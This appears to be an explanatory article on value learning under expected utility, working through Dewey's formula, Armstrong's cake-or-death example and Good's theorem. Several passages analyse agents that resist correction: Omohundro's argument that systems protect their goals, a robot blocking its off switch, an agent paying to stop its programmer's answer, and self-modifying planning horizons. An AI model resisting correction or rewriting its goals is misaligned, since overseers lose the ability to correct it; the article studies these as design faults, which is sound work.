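# Value learning and self-modification under expected utility: judging future actions by present or future goals

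## Expected utility when the goal itself is uncertain

In value learning, an agent is unsure of its own goals and learns more about them as it acts. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Value learning is part of decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Economists took it up in the 1970s to describe consumers who don't yet know what they like. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up later because they wanted machines that could serve goals nobody had been able to write down in full.

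Most of decision theory treats the goal as known and only the world as uncertain. When the goal is also uncertain, an agent that plans ahead must decide whether to judge its future actions by its present goals or by the goals it will have when it acts. This choice affects whether the agent tries to learn about its goals, whether it rewrites them, and whether it lets anyone else correct them.

### A decision with one settled goal

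Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. It starts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a probability function, which gives numbers between 0 and 1. A higher utility means a better outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

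EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a) is the conditional probability of that outcome given the action. The bar means "given". Under this theory, the agent should take the action with the highest EU.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that must bring a customer a sandwich. We can add numbers to this example. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work. Delivering the sandwich to the right place has a utility of 10, and delivering it to the wrong place has a utility of 0. Before leaving, the drone may check the customer's calendar, which lowers utility by 1 and shows the right place nine times in ten.

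This makes a small decision tree. The drone first either looks at the calendar or doesn't. If it looks, chance determines whether the calendar shows "home" or "work". Then the drone picks a destination, and the customer is there or isn't. The calendar shows "work" correctly in 45% of all cases (half of 90%) and wrongly in 5%, so it shows "work" half the time. When it does, the probability that the customer is at work is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9. This change from 0.5 before seeing the calendar to 0.9 after is an example of Bayesian updating.

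The drone receives new information between choices, so this is a sequential decision. We therefore evaluate a whole policy, which is a rule that specifies what the drone does at every point it might reach in the decision tree.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Don't look; fly to either place | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Look, then fly home whatever the calendar shows | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Look, then fly where the calendar shows | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
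| Look, then fly to the other place | 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 |

We can find the best policy by working backwards, first determining the best final choice in each situation and then carrying the resulting values back to the first choice. Looking does not itself deliver a sandwich, so its value comes entirely from the better choice that follows.

Any preferences that rank every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles can be expressed as a utility function, as Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. One argument for having such preferences is that cycles waste resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between them and wasting fuel. Such arguments assume that the traveller's preferences stay the same during the trip. London and Mohseni (2025) object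 that the best arguments for maximising expected utility in general also presume a stable set of values. In their models, agents who refine their preferences do systematically better than naive maximisers of expected utility.

### A decision with a pool of possible goals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, dropped the assumption of a settled goal for artificial agents. His worry was reinforcement learning, the method by which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward is then the program's goal, he argued, and human goals are something else, so a very capable program of this kind would often work at cross-purposes to people. He proposed instead an agent that starts with a pool of candidate utility functions, any of which might be the correct one, and a rule for what counts as evidence among them. In slightly simplified notation, such an agent gives each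 available action a the value

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | p, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

and takes the action with the highest V. The symbols are these:

- p is the past, everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- h is a complete interaction history, the full run of actions and observations from the agent's first step to its last. The post *Reward function learning* writes it out as a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on: action, observation, action, observation.
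- P(h | p, a) is the probability that the complete history turns out to be h, given the past and given that the agent now does a. It includes a forecast of the agent's own later actions.
- U is one candidate utility function from the pool, and U(h) is the number that this candidate gives to the history h.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the correct candidate, given everything that happens in h.
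- Σₕ adds up over all possible histories, and Σᵤ over all candidates in the pool.

The expression in square brackets averages a history's scores under all the candidate utility functions, weighting each score by that candidate's probability. Most importantly, this probability is conditional on h, the whole history, including the parts that have not happened yet when the agent chooses.

Suppose the drone has two candidate goals instead of the single goal of feeding the customer. One assigns a utility of 10 to a sandwich at home and 0 to a sandwich at work, the other assigns the reverse, and both subtract 1 for looking at the calendar. The calendar is now evidence about which goal is correct.

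In present-mixture scoring, an agent scores later actions by today's probabilities over the candidate goals, even where its later self will know more. Suppose the drone scores its later flight this way, and today's odds are even. A flight to either work or home is then worth 5 if the drone doesn't check the calendar first, and 4 if it does. Checking appears to lower the score and bring no benefit, so the drone picks a destination at random and is wrong half the time. If it had checked, it would have flown to the right place nine times in ten.

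Dewey's formula gives a different result. In a history where the calendar shows "work", the work candidate has probability 0.9, so a flight to work is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. By symmetry, the "home" branch is also worth 8. Looking is therefore worth 8 and not looking is worth 5, so the drone looks. We can call this world-conditional scoring, because the agent scores each possible world by the probabilities that hold in that world.

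The 8 and the 5 match the numbers from the first tree, where the goal was known and only the customer's location was uncertain. They match because the square bracket depends only on h, so the whole bracket can be treated as a single fixed utility function over histories. *Value learners & wireheading* concludes that an agent that changes its utility function according to its history is, seen from outside, an agent with one utility function. The post acknowledges that the sandwich example doesn't need a set of candidate utility functions. Using candidates helps when the designers cannot state the fixed function but can say what would count as evidence about it. Dewey's proposal depends on the designers getting that rule of evidence right. It also requires a sum over every possible future, which no machine can compute, and the post criticizes the design for handling shortcuts badly.

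Multiplying all of a utility function's numbers by ten leaves its preferences unchanged, so the scale doesn't matter to an agent with a single goal, but it can change the decision when several candidate goals are mixed. Suppose the work candidate is multiplied by ten, so that it gives 100 for a sandwich at work, while the home candidate still gives 10 for one at home. If the calendar shows "home", flying home is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and flying to work is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the drone flies to work even though the customer is very likely at home. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who calls the quantity "expected expected utility", showed that decisions made this way are sensitive to how each candidate is written down. He avoided the problem by assuming that all candidates agree on the best outcome and on the worst, which the drone's two candidates don't. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential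 Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, doesn't need that assumption. His decision maker compares hypothetical gambles over both the reward and the correct goal, and her answers fix a common scale. This may work for a patient person, but it is less clear where a machine's designers would get such answers, and every mixture in what follows assumes that someone has already settled the scale.

### Adaptive utility

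The mixture predates Dewey's use of it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon observed in 1955 that an organism can't tell how well it likes cheese before it has eaten some. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot built a theory on this remark in the mid-1970s and called it adaptive utility. They objected that in standard decision theory, new information can change a person's probabilities, but there is no provision for it to change her utilities. They restated this objection in their later book, *Adaptive Utility* (1987).

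Houlding's version of the theory gives the decision maker an unknown "state of mind", written θ. Each value of θ stands for one possible set of true preferences, and the adaptive utility of a reward is the average of u(r | θ) over her beliefs about θ. His running example is a woman who has eaten many apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If she will buy only one lunch, she should take the apple, because the banana is worth 5 on average. She would make the same choice if she knew for certain that a banana was worth 5, and uncertainty about her own taste never makes a difference in a single decision. If she will buy two lunches, two apples are worth 12. Starting with a banana gives her 5 on average on the first day. On the second day she knows her taste and chooses either a banana worth 10 or an apple worth 6, which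 averages 8. The total is 13, so she should start with the banana. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this sort of early trial as an investment that yields information, and the more a consumer experiments in the early periods, the sooner she knows her own utility function.

There is only weak evidence that people behave this way. Houlding reports a study by Erdem and Keane, who followed the laundry detergent purchases of 3,000 American households over about three years. A model in which shoppers tried unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fit the data only slightly better than one in which they bought whichever brand looked best at the time.

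Earlier work in artificial intelligence had also dealt with uncertain utility functions. Traditional decision theory requires full knowledge of the affected person's utility function, which is hard to get, so Chajewska et al. (2000) designed a procedure for making decisions with partial knowledge of it. Their uncertainty was about the preferences of someone who could answer questions about them, whereas in Dewey's proposal the uncertain utility function is the machine's own goal.

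### Learning a fact, learning a goal, losing a goal

An agent such as the drone may act differently tomorrow because it has learned a fact, because it has learned which of its candidate goals is correct, or because something has replaced its goal. An observer who sees only its behaviour may not be able to tell which.

A delivery agent learns a fact when its only goal is to feed the customer and the calendar changes its estimate of where she is. Its utility function stays the same. If the agent is instead unsure whether its goal is to deliver to her home or her work, and the calendar shifts probability from one to the other, it learns about which goal is correct. The candidate goals and the rule linking evidence to them stay the same. If a stranger breaks into the software and writes in a warehouse's address, the agent's goal is replaced. Nobody has discovered that the warehouse was the right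 destination, and neither candidate goal assigned any utility to going there.

In Dewey's formula, the break-in is one more event in the history h. It changes what the drone will do afterwards. It also changes P(U | h), the standard by which the drone judges that history in advance, if and only if the designers' rule counts such an event as evidence. The updating in the formula is mathematical and separate from any change to the drone's memory chips.

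In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent has learned its goal or had it replaced. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a value learner as selecting the values it will come to possess. He offers two ways to model it: as one agent that learns by shifting its probabilities over values, or as a series of separate agents, each handing over to the next. Economists have disagreed about the same question in consumers. Cyert and DeGroot took fads as a sign that consumers revise their beliefs about what they like. Houlding thinks it more likely that the likes themselves have changed, and he excludes such cases from adaptive utility, where true preferences are fixed and only beliefs about them change. Philosophers discuss the same distinction under the name of preference change.

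Self-modification is an action by which an agent changes its own later policy or utility function. A drone modifies itself when it installs a faster route planner or replaces the customer's address with a different one.

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist shutdown or correction by the people responsible for it. For example, a chess-playing robot is not corrigible if it blocks its off switch because it can't win games without power.

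The classic argument that agents will resist changes to their goals comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. An agent considering a change to its utility function predicts what it would do afterwards and scores that prediction with its current utility function. A system that values books would give a very low score to a future in which its changed self burns them, so it would act to prevent the change. Omohundro concluded that almost all systems will therefore protect their utility functions, though later theorems add conditions to this claim. He allowed three exceptions: when the utility function refers to its own stored contents, when it is so large that deleting unused parts saves useful space, and when visibly valuing retaliation would deter an enemy in a conflict.

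The sandwich drone and the book lover each foresee a later self that will choose by a different standard from today's. The drone should score its later flight by the opinion it will have after reading the calendar, because if it uses today's opinion, it delivers half its sandwiches to an empty room. By Omohundro's reasoning, though, the book lover scores the later bonfire by what it values today. Economists have tried a cruder rule, which Houlding traces to Witsenhausen, in which the agent assumes at each step that its present preferences are permanent, chooses accordingly, and reconsiders at the next choice. The agent then doesn't have to forecast its own tastes, but it may make early commitments that are hard to undo. None of these examples settles the general question of whether an agent that expects its goals to look different tomorrow should score tomorrow's actions by its present goals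 or its future ones.

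## The cake-or-death example and the missing condition

Armstrong built a small example in which an agent chooses opposite actions depending on whether it scores them by its present or future goals. He first worked it out in a 2012 blog post, *Cake, or death!*, and returned to it in his 2015 paper. The name comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

The agent has two candidate utility functions. One gives 1 for every cake the agent bakes and nothing for anything else, and the other gives 1 for every death it causes. The agent thinks each is 50% likely to be correct. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it may ask its programmer which candidate is correct. There is no penalty for asking, and the agent trusts the answer completely.

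Armstrong distinguishes three worlds, where a world is a full account of what happens, including what the agent does. The agent can forecast its own behaviour in each. If it hears "cake", it will care only about cakes and will bake one. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask, it will still be undecided when it acts, so it will value one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, and will cause the deaths.

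| World | What the agent does | Score by the cake candidate | Score by the death candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: it asks and hears "cake" | Bakes one cake | 1 | 0 |
| w₂: it asks and hears "death" | Causes three deaths | 0 | 3 |
| w₃: it doesn't ask | Causes three deaths | 0 | 3 |

An agent that wants to satisfy the correct candidate should ask, since asking carries no penalty and might keep it from doing the wrong thing. Whether it asks depends on one term in the formula it uses.

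### The two formulas

World-conditional scoring, in Armstrong's notation, gives each action a the value

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w) ]

Present-mixture scoring gives it the value

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u P(C(u) | e, a) × u(w) ]

Here e is the evidence the agent has so far, w is a possible world, u(w) is the number that candidate u gives to that world, and C(u) means "u is the correct candidate". The formulas differ only in what the probability of C(u) is conditioned on. World-conditional scoring uses w, so the probability can vary from world to world, while present-mixture scoring uses e and the action a, which are the same in every world the action might lead to.

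Dewey's *value loading*, an article for the wiki of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a simple example of a probability that depends on the world. If an AI completely trusts its programmers, the cake candidate has probability 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better, and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the same arrangement in words. The agent assigns probabilities to possible worlds and, conditional on each world, to which set of values is correct.

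We can now score the two actions. Under present-mixture scoring, both candidates keep a probability of 0.5 in every world:

- Asking: one cake, which today's mixture scores at 0.5, or three deaths, which it scores at 1.5, with equal chances, for an average of 1
- Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the agent doesn't ask, and it kills three people. Under world-conditional scoring, the cake candidate has probability 1 in w₁ and the death candidate has probability 1 in w₂. Nothing changes in w₃, where the agent learns nothing:

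- Asking: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2
- Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

This agent asks.

The present-mixture agent correctly assigns a probability of one half to hearing "cake" and one half to the cake candidate being correct. Its mistake is to multiply these probabilities as if the two events were independent. This gives weight to cases that can't occur, such as the trusted programmer answering "cake" when death is correct.

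| Programmer's answer | Correct candidate | Score by the correct candidate | Weight in present-mixture scoring | Weight in world-conditional scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cake | Death | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Death | Cake | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Death | Death | 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum of the scores is 1 under present-mixture scoring and 2 under world-conditional scoring, as before. The present-mixture agent plans as though the programmer's answer were unrelated to the truth, even though it knows it will believe that answer.

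Armstrong calls this the naive cake-or-death problem. He defines it as an agent judging its future self's actions by its current values instead of the values it will hold when it acts. He adds that such an agent will generally resist changes to its values. In the example, it would refuse a free answer and would give up to 0.5 utility to stop the programmer from volunteering one.

### Uncertainty is different from compromise

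The present-mixture calculation would be correct for an agent that values both goals. Suppose a town council cares equally about parks and libraries, and can afford one park or three libraries. The councillors give each park and each library half a point, so one park scores 0.5 and three libraries score 1.5. Someone offers them a pill that would make them all care only about parks or all care only about libraries, with equal chances. If they take it, they will build one park half the time and three libraries half the time. That averages 1 by their present standard, so they should refuse the pill and build the libraries.

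The council and the agent both assign one half to each option, but the council's halves are how much it cares about each of two things, while the agent's are how likely each candidate is to be the only one that matters. The agent learns something it wanted to know from the programmer's answer, whereas the councillors learn nothing from the pill. Present-mixture scoring treats an agent that is uncertain about its goal as if it had settled on a compromise between the candidates, and an agent with a settled goal has good reason to protect it.

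### Other odds and other yields

Armstrong gives only the one set of numbers. The general version below is a derivation added to his example.

Let p be the probability that the cake candidate is correct, c the number of cakes the agent can bake, and d the number of deaths it can cause. Asking still loses the agent no utility, and the answer is always correct. If the agent doesn't ask, it takes whichever option currently looks better, and its expected utility is the larger of pc and (1 − p)d.

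If it asks, it hears "cake" with probability p and bakes c cakes. Present-mixture scoring values those cakes at pc. It hears "death" with probability 1 − p and causes d deaths, which present-mixture scoring values at (1 − p)d. Asking is therefore worth

p × pc + (1 − p) × (1 − p)d = p²c + (1 − p)²d

This is a weighted average of pc and (1 − p)d, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Under present-mixture scoring, asking therefore never scores higher than not asking.

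World-conditional scoring values the c cakes at c, because the agent bakes them only where the cake candidate is correct, and it values the d deaths at d for the same reason. Asking is then worth

pc + (1 − p)d

This is the sum of the same two numbers, and since neither is negative, the sum can't be less than the larger of them. So asking never scores lower than not asking under world-conditional scoring.

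With one cake and three deaths, different starting odds give these values:

| Probability that cake is correct | Not asking | Asking, present-mixture | Asking, world-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.44 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 1.2 |

At 0.75, the two options look equally good today, so a present-mixture agent doesn't care which one its later self picks. The sandwich drone was in this position, so it had no reason to avoid the calendar apart from the effort of looking. The cake-or-death agent avoids the answer because it prefers one option today, and the answer might make its later self choose the other. This preference depends partly on the scale. If the designers decided that three deaths should count for no more than one cake, the agent at even odds would see neither harm nor benefit in asking.

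The same reasoning covers any number of candidates and options. Whatever the agent picks after learning about its goals, that pick can't score higher under today's mixture than the option that already scores highest. An agent that scores options this way can therefore never expect to gain from information that bears only on its goals.

### The gap between the two scores is a covariance

For the agent that asks, the world-conditional score exceeds the present-mixture score by

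pc + (1 − p)d − p²c − (1 − p)²d = p(1 − p)(c + d)

In Armstrong's example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which matches the difference between 2 and 1.

The expression is a sum of two covariances. A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For the cake candidate, the two quantities are the probability the agent gives that candidate after the answer and the score the candidate assigns to what the agent then does. These are 1 and c after "cake", and both 0 after "death". The average of their product is pc, and the product of their averages is p × pc, so the covariance is pc − p²c, or p(1 − p)c. The death candidate contributes p(1 − p)d in the same way. With Armstrong's numbers, the two covariances are 0.25 and 0.75, which sum to 1.

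In general, for any action,

world-conditional score − present-mixture score = Σ_u Cov( P(C(u) | w), u(w) )

This also holds for unreliable answers, provided that today's credence in each candidate equals the average of the agent's possible later credences. That condition fails if the agent can already predict the answer but hasn't adjusted its credences to match. We can check the result with the drone. If looking at the calendar raises its credence in the work candidate to 0.9, it flies to work, which scores 10 under that candidate. If its credence falls to 0.1, it flies to the customer's home, which scores 0. The covariance between credence and score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2. The home candidate adds another 2. The total of 4 is the difference between the value of looking under world-conditional scoring, which was 8, and its value under present-mixture scoring, which was 4.

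The covariance is positive when the later self acts on whichever candidate it has come to believe in, because each candidate then does well in the worlds where it is probably correct. It is zero when the answer has no effect on what the agent does. If the programmer is right only 60% of the time, an agent that hears "cake" would value one cake at 0.6 and three deaths at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so it would cause the deaths whatever the programmer said. Asking is then worth 1.5 under both formulas, the same as not asking. If the programmer is right 90% of the time, the agent follows the answer, and asking is worth 1.8 under world-conditional scoring but only 1 under present-mixture scoring. A present-mixture agent therefore avoids advice about its goals only when the advice is reliable enough to change what it does.

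### The agent still wants ordinary facts

An agent with this fault still values some information. Armstrong also describes a version in which the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't know which is the plentiful one. If it can find out before it acts, it will make three of the plentiful one, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its present mixture. If it can't find out, either choice produces two items on average, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The agent would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.5 in expected utility to learn which is which.

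World-conditional scoring also gives 1.5 and 1. Learning how many cakes the agent can bake doesn't change the probability that cake is the correct goal, so the credences are the same in every world and the covariances are zero. Both formulas preserve the link between how many cakes the agent can bake and the consequences of its actions, because P(w | e, a) and u(w) both depend on the world.

This makes the fault hard to spot from outside. The agent would check its oven and count its eggs as carefully as a well-designed one. It would avoid only questions about what its goals should be, and an observer might not think to test those separately.

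Armstrong drew a related contrast in a 2016 post, *Learning values versus learning knowledge*. An AI that talks to people benefits from knowing exactly what they mean by "chocolate bar". But if its designers tell it to make chocolate bars and leave it to learn the definition, it has a reason to prefer a definition that is easy to satisfy over an accurate one. Commenters objected that this happens only if designers separate an AI's goals from the knowledge it updates, which nobody has a reason to do. Present-mixture scoring is a small example of this separation, and designers can evidently introduce it by accident. The agent plans for worlds in which it will know more, but it scores all of them with credences that ignore the new knowledge. Another participant replied that connecting goals to knowledge isn't enough, because the terms in the goals must also come to mean what people intend. This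 also applies to world-conditional scoring, which makes the agent's goals depend on evidence but doesn't guarantee that the designers chose the right dependence.

### Why designers make the mistake

Armstrong says that the error is obvious in his toy model but easy to make without realising it, and that the faulty formula came from a common way of writing the rule. The formula looks natural because decision theorists usually condition on what the agent knows and what it does, as in P(C(u) | e, a).

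A simple test in which the agent learns nothing between its first choice and its last won't reveal the fault, because the credences never change and both formulas give the same result. The fault appears only when the agent plans for a later self that will know more about its goals. Experience with ordinary agents is also misleading, because an agent with a single known utility function is right to score its later actions by the one it has now. If a programmer stores the current average of the candidate utility functions as the agent's goal and passes it to a planning routine, the result is a present-mixture agent, even if the programmer never wrote down either formula.

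One way to avoid the mistake is to treat the correct goal as a hidden fact about the world. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, recast the example as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the agent can't see the whole state of its surroundings and has to infer the rest from observations. The hidden state is either "cake" or "death". Baking earns 1 in the cake state, killing earns 3 in the death state, and everything else earns 0. To evaluate a policy, we work out what it earns in each hidden state and then average over the states:

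| Policy | If cake is correct | If death is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do as the programmer says | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each column assumes that one candidate is correct and scores everything by that candidate, so today's mixture isn't used. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent's objective stays fixed while its beliefs about the objective change, so it can't make its objective easier by avoiding information. Armstrong's world-conditional formula also gives 2 here, so the two approaches agree on this problem. They differ when the agent doesn't ask, because Armstrong's w₃ contains no answer, whereas the hidden state exists whether or not anyone asks about it. One reader of *Cake, or death!* preferred a similar definition of a world, as something that determines what would happen under each strategy the agent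 might follow. The difference between the approaches matters if the agent can predict the programmer's answer.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, call the example's moral theory very odd because it makes killing three people the morally best act in the death state. They also object that the agent's policy is "sensible" only in that it maximises expected reward, which doesn't make it moral. These are fair criticisms of the example as evidence that a machine can learn ethics, but they don't affect its use as a test of scoring rules, because the arithmetic would be the same if the options were parks and libraries.

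Any real machine has to approximate the correct formula, and the approximation can reintroduce the mistake. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Its horizon moves one step later with each step it takes, so by its present standard its later self will attend to things that don't matter. It therefore wants to rewrite itself so that its horizon stays at the same date. A commenter there compares it to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan that falls due just after that. In two years he will be worrying about repayment, which will spoil his enjoyment. Like the cake-or-death agent, he judges his later self by his present standard, so his best plan includes some way to keep that self from worrying.

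### Whether Dewey's formula has the same fault

Armstrong says in a footnote that some papers mix the two approaches, and he cites *Learning What to Value*. His reason is that Dewey's formula doesn't distinguish between worlds whose differences the agent can't observe.

In Dewey's formula, the probability of each candidate depends on the complete history h, which includes the programmer's answer. The answers "cake" and "death" therefore give different histories, and the cake candidate can have probability 1 in one and 0 in the other. Asking is worth 2, as in world-conditional scoring, so Dewey's agent doesn't have Armstrong's naive cake-or-death problem.

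Armstrong's point does apply when something important happens out of the agent's sight. Suppose the agent can hand the job over to the programmer, who knows which candidate is correct and will bake one cake or cause three deaths accordingly, in another building. The agent will never find out which happened. World-conditional scoring values handing over at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. For Dewey's agent, both outcomes belong to the same history, "handed over and saw nothing", and each candidate must assign that history a single number. If the number is an average over what may have happened, the cake candidate assigns 0.5 and the death candidate assigns 1.5. The candidates are still at even odds, so handing over is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. The agent refuses to hand over because it values doing the killing itself at 1.5.

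The designers could prevent this by scoring the unseen outcome under each candidate as if that candidate were the correct one, which brings the value back to 2. They could also define the candidates over worlds instead of histories, as Armstrong does. They would then have to specify all the possible worlds, which Dewey lists among the challenging parts of the formula.

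## What it is worth to learn one's own goals

In Armstrong's example, a free and completely reliable answer about its goal raises the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 2. Answers are seldom free or completely reliable, so we need a more general way to calculate what an answer is worth. Decision theorists already had a method for ordinary facts, and it also works for goals under conditions that are sometimes hard to meet.

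### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Skyrms recounts in *The Value of Knowledge* that L. J. Savage had published a form of the result in 1954. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched another in the 1920s, which was published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

Suppose an agent can either choose an action now, or first learn the answer to a question and then choose from the same actions. Call the possible answers e₁, e₂ and so on, and let EU(a | eₖ) be the expected utility of action a by the probabilities the agent would have after hearing eₖ. Today's expected utility of an action is the average of these later values, weighted by how likely each answer is. The two plans are therefore worth:

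- Choosing now: maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) × EU(a | eₖ)
- Learning first: Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxₐ EU(a | eₖ)

Here maxₐ means the largest value any available action gives. An agent that learns before choosing can pick a different action for each answer, instead of having to pick one action for all of them.

To prove the theorem, let a* be the best action today. After any answer, a* is still available, so the best action then is worth at least as much as a*. Averaged over the answers, learning first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now. The gain is zero if a* stays among the best actions whatever the answer, and positive otherwise. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare choosing now to a government that sets one tax regime for the whole country, and learning first to a government that picks the best regime for each state, which can't do worse because it can always pick the same regime for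 every state.

The proof assumes that the agent will update its probabilities correctly and then take the best action, and that it knows in advance that it will do both. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who should avoid an experiment because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

The information must also be free, which *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) defines as leaving the utility of every outcome unchanged. Learning the end of a novel you are about to read isn't free, even if it costs no money, because it spoils the book.

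Finally, looking must not change the facts that the decision depends on. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is, which uses it up.

The answer doesn't have to be certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to observations that only make a claim more or less probable. Skyrms showed that the details of the observation don't matter, provided the agent trusts the process that will change its mind. To trust it, the agent must now be 90% sure of a claim on the supposition that it will end up 90% sure of it. This is a form of van Fraassen's reflection principle. Ulysses doesn't meet this condition before he hears the sirens, because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe and doesn't now regard that as evidence of their safety.

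### The correct goal as an unknown fact

Good's proof holds whatever the unknown fact is about, so the fact can be which candidate utility function is correct, as with Abel and colleagues' hidden state. Free information about goals therefore never lowers expected utility either.

Good's proof uses EU(a | eₖ), the expected utility of action a given answer eₖ, both to predict what the agent will choose after hearing the answer and to measure how good that choice is. Present-mixture scoring measures the choice by today's probabilities instead, so the agent never expects an adviser's answer to improve its choice.

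Good's theorem requires the correct goal to be fixed before the agent asks the programmer. If the programmer's answer determines which candidate goal is correct instead of reporting it, asking changes the fact the agent is trying to learn, and the proof doesn't apply.

### An adviser who is sometimes wrong

Suppose the programmer answers correctly with probability q, whichever candidate is correct. As in Armstrong's example, the two candidates are equally likely, and the agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. These calculations are additions to his example.

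After hearing "cake", the agent gives the cake candidate a probability of q. One cake is then worth q and three deaths are worth 3(1 − q), so the agent bakes only if q is above 0.75. After hearing "death", it causes three deaths, which are worth 3q. Each answer comes up half the time, so for q above 0.75, asking is worth

0.5 × q + 0.5 × 3q = 2q

Not asking has an expected utility of 1.5, so the gain from asking is 2q − 1.5 when q is above 0.75. If q is 0.75 or lower, the agent causes the deaths whatever answer it hears, so asking gains nothing.

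| Probability that the answer is right | What the agent does after "cake" | Expected utility of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Causes three deaths | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Bakes one cake | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Bakes one cake | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Bakes one cake | 2 | 0.5 |

(An adviser who is wrong more than three times in four is useful again, because the agent can do the opposite of what he recommends.)

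If asking reduces utility by k, the agent should ask only when 2q − 1.5 is greater than k. When k is 0.1, the adviser must be right more than 80% of the time. When k is 0.5 or more, even a perfect adviser isn't worth consulting.

The agent may not know how reliable the programmer is. Suppose it thinks he is equally likely to be always right or right 60% of the time. His answer is then right with probability 0.8, and asking him raises expected utility by 0.1. If the agent could first find out how reliable he is, it would follow his answer in the first case and gain 0.5, and ignore it in the second and gain nothing. The average gain is 0.25, so learning his reliability first is worth another 0.15.

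Weak advice can also be worth more when combined. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Either one alone is worth nothing. But if both say "cake", the probability that cake is correct rises to about 0.84, which is enough for the agent to bake. They both say "cake" and are right in 24.5% of all cases, and both say it and are wrong in 4.5%. Baking in these cases adds 0.245 to expected utility, where killing would have added 3 × 0.045 = 0.135, so the pair is worth 0.11. An agent that considers one question at a time, and asks it only if the answer alone could change its action, would consult neither adviser.

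### Refining one's values

The cake-or-death agent has a complete list of candidate goals and needs to find out which is correct. But people often haven't yet worked out what they care about in a choice. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for this case in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*.

They work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory in which actions, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions. The agent gives each proposition a probability and a utility. The utility of a broad proposition is the average utility of the more specific ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. An agent refines an action by splitting it into more specific versions that it hadn't considered.

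In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting for all of it, and sharing looks no better than fighting. On reflection, the arborist realises she wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker realises he wants the rind for his pastries. They can now distinguish two ways of sharing the orange, one in which each gets the part they want and one in which each gets the other part.

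Suppose the arborist expects, before she reflects, that one version will turn out to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she doesn't know which. If she agrees to share without reflecting, she gets either version with equal chances, so sharing is worth 5 to her on average. If she reflects first, she can propose the version worth 8.

The theorem rests on what London and Mohseni call the Refinement Reflection Principle. An agent's present utility for an action must equal the utility she expects to give it after reflection:

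U₀(A) = E[ p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂ ]

Here A is the action and U₀(A) is its utility today. After reflection, its two forms have utilities u₁ and u₂, and p is the probability that A would take the first form. E is the average over all the ways reflection might turn out. The arborist satisfies the principle, because 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

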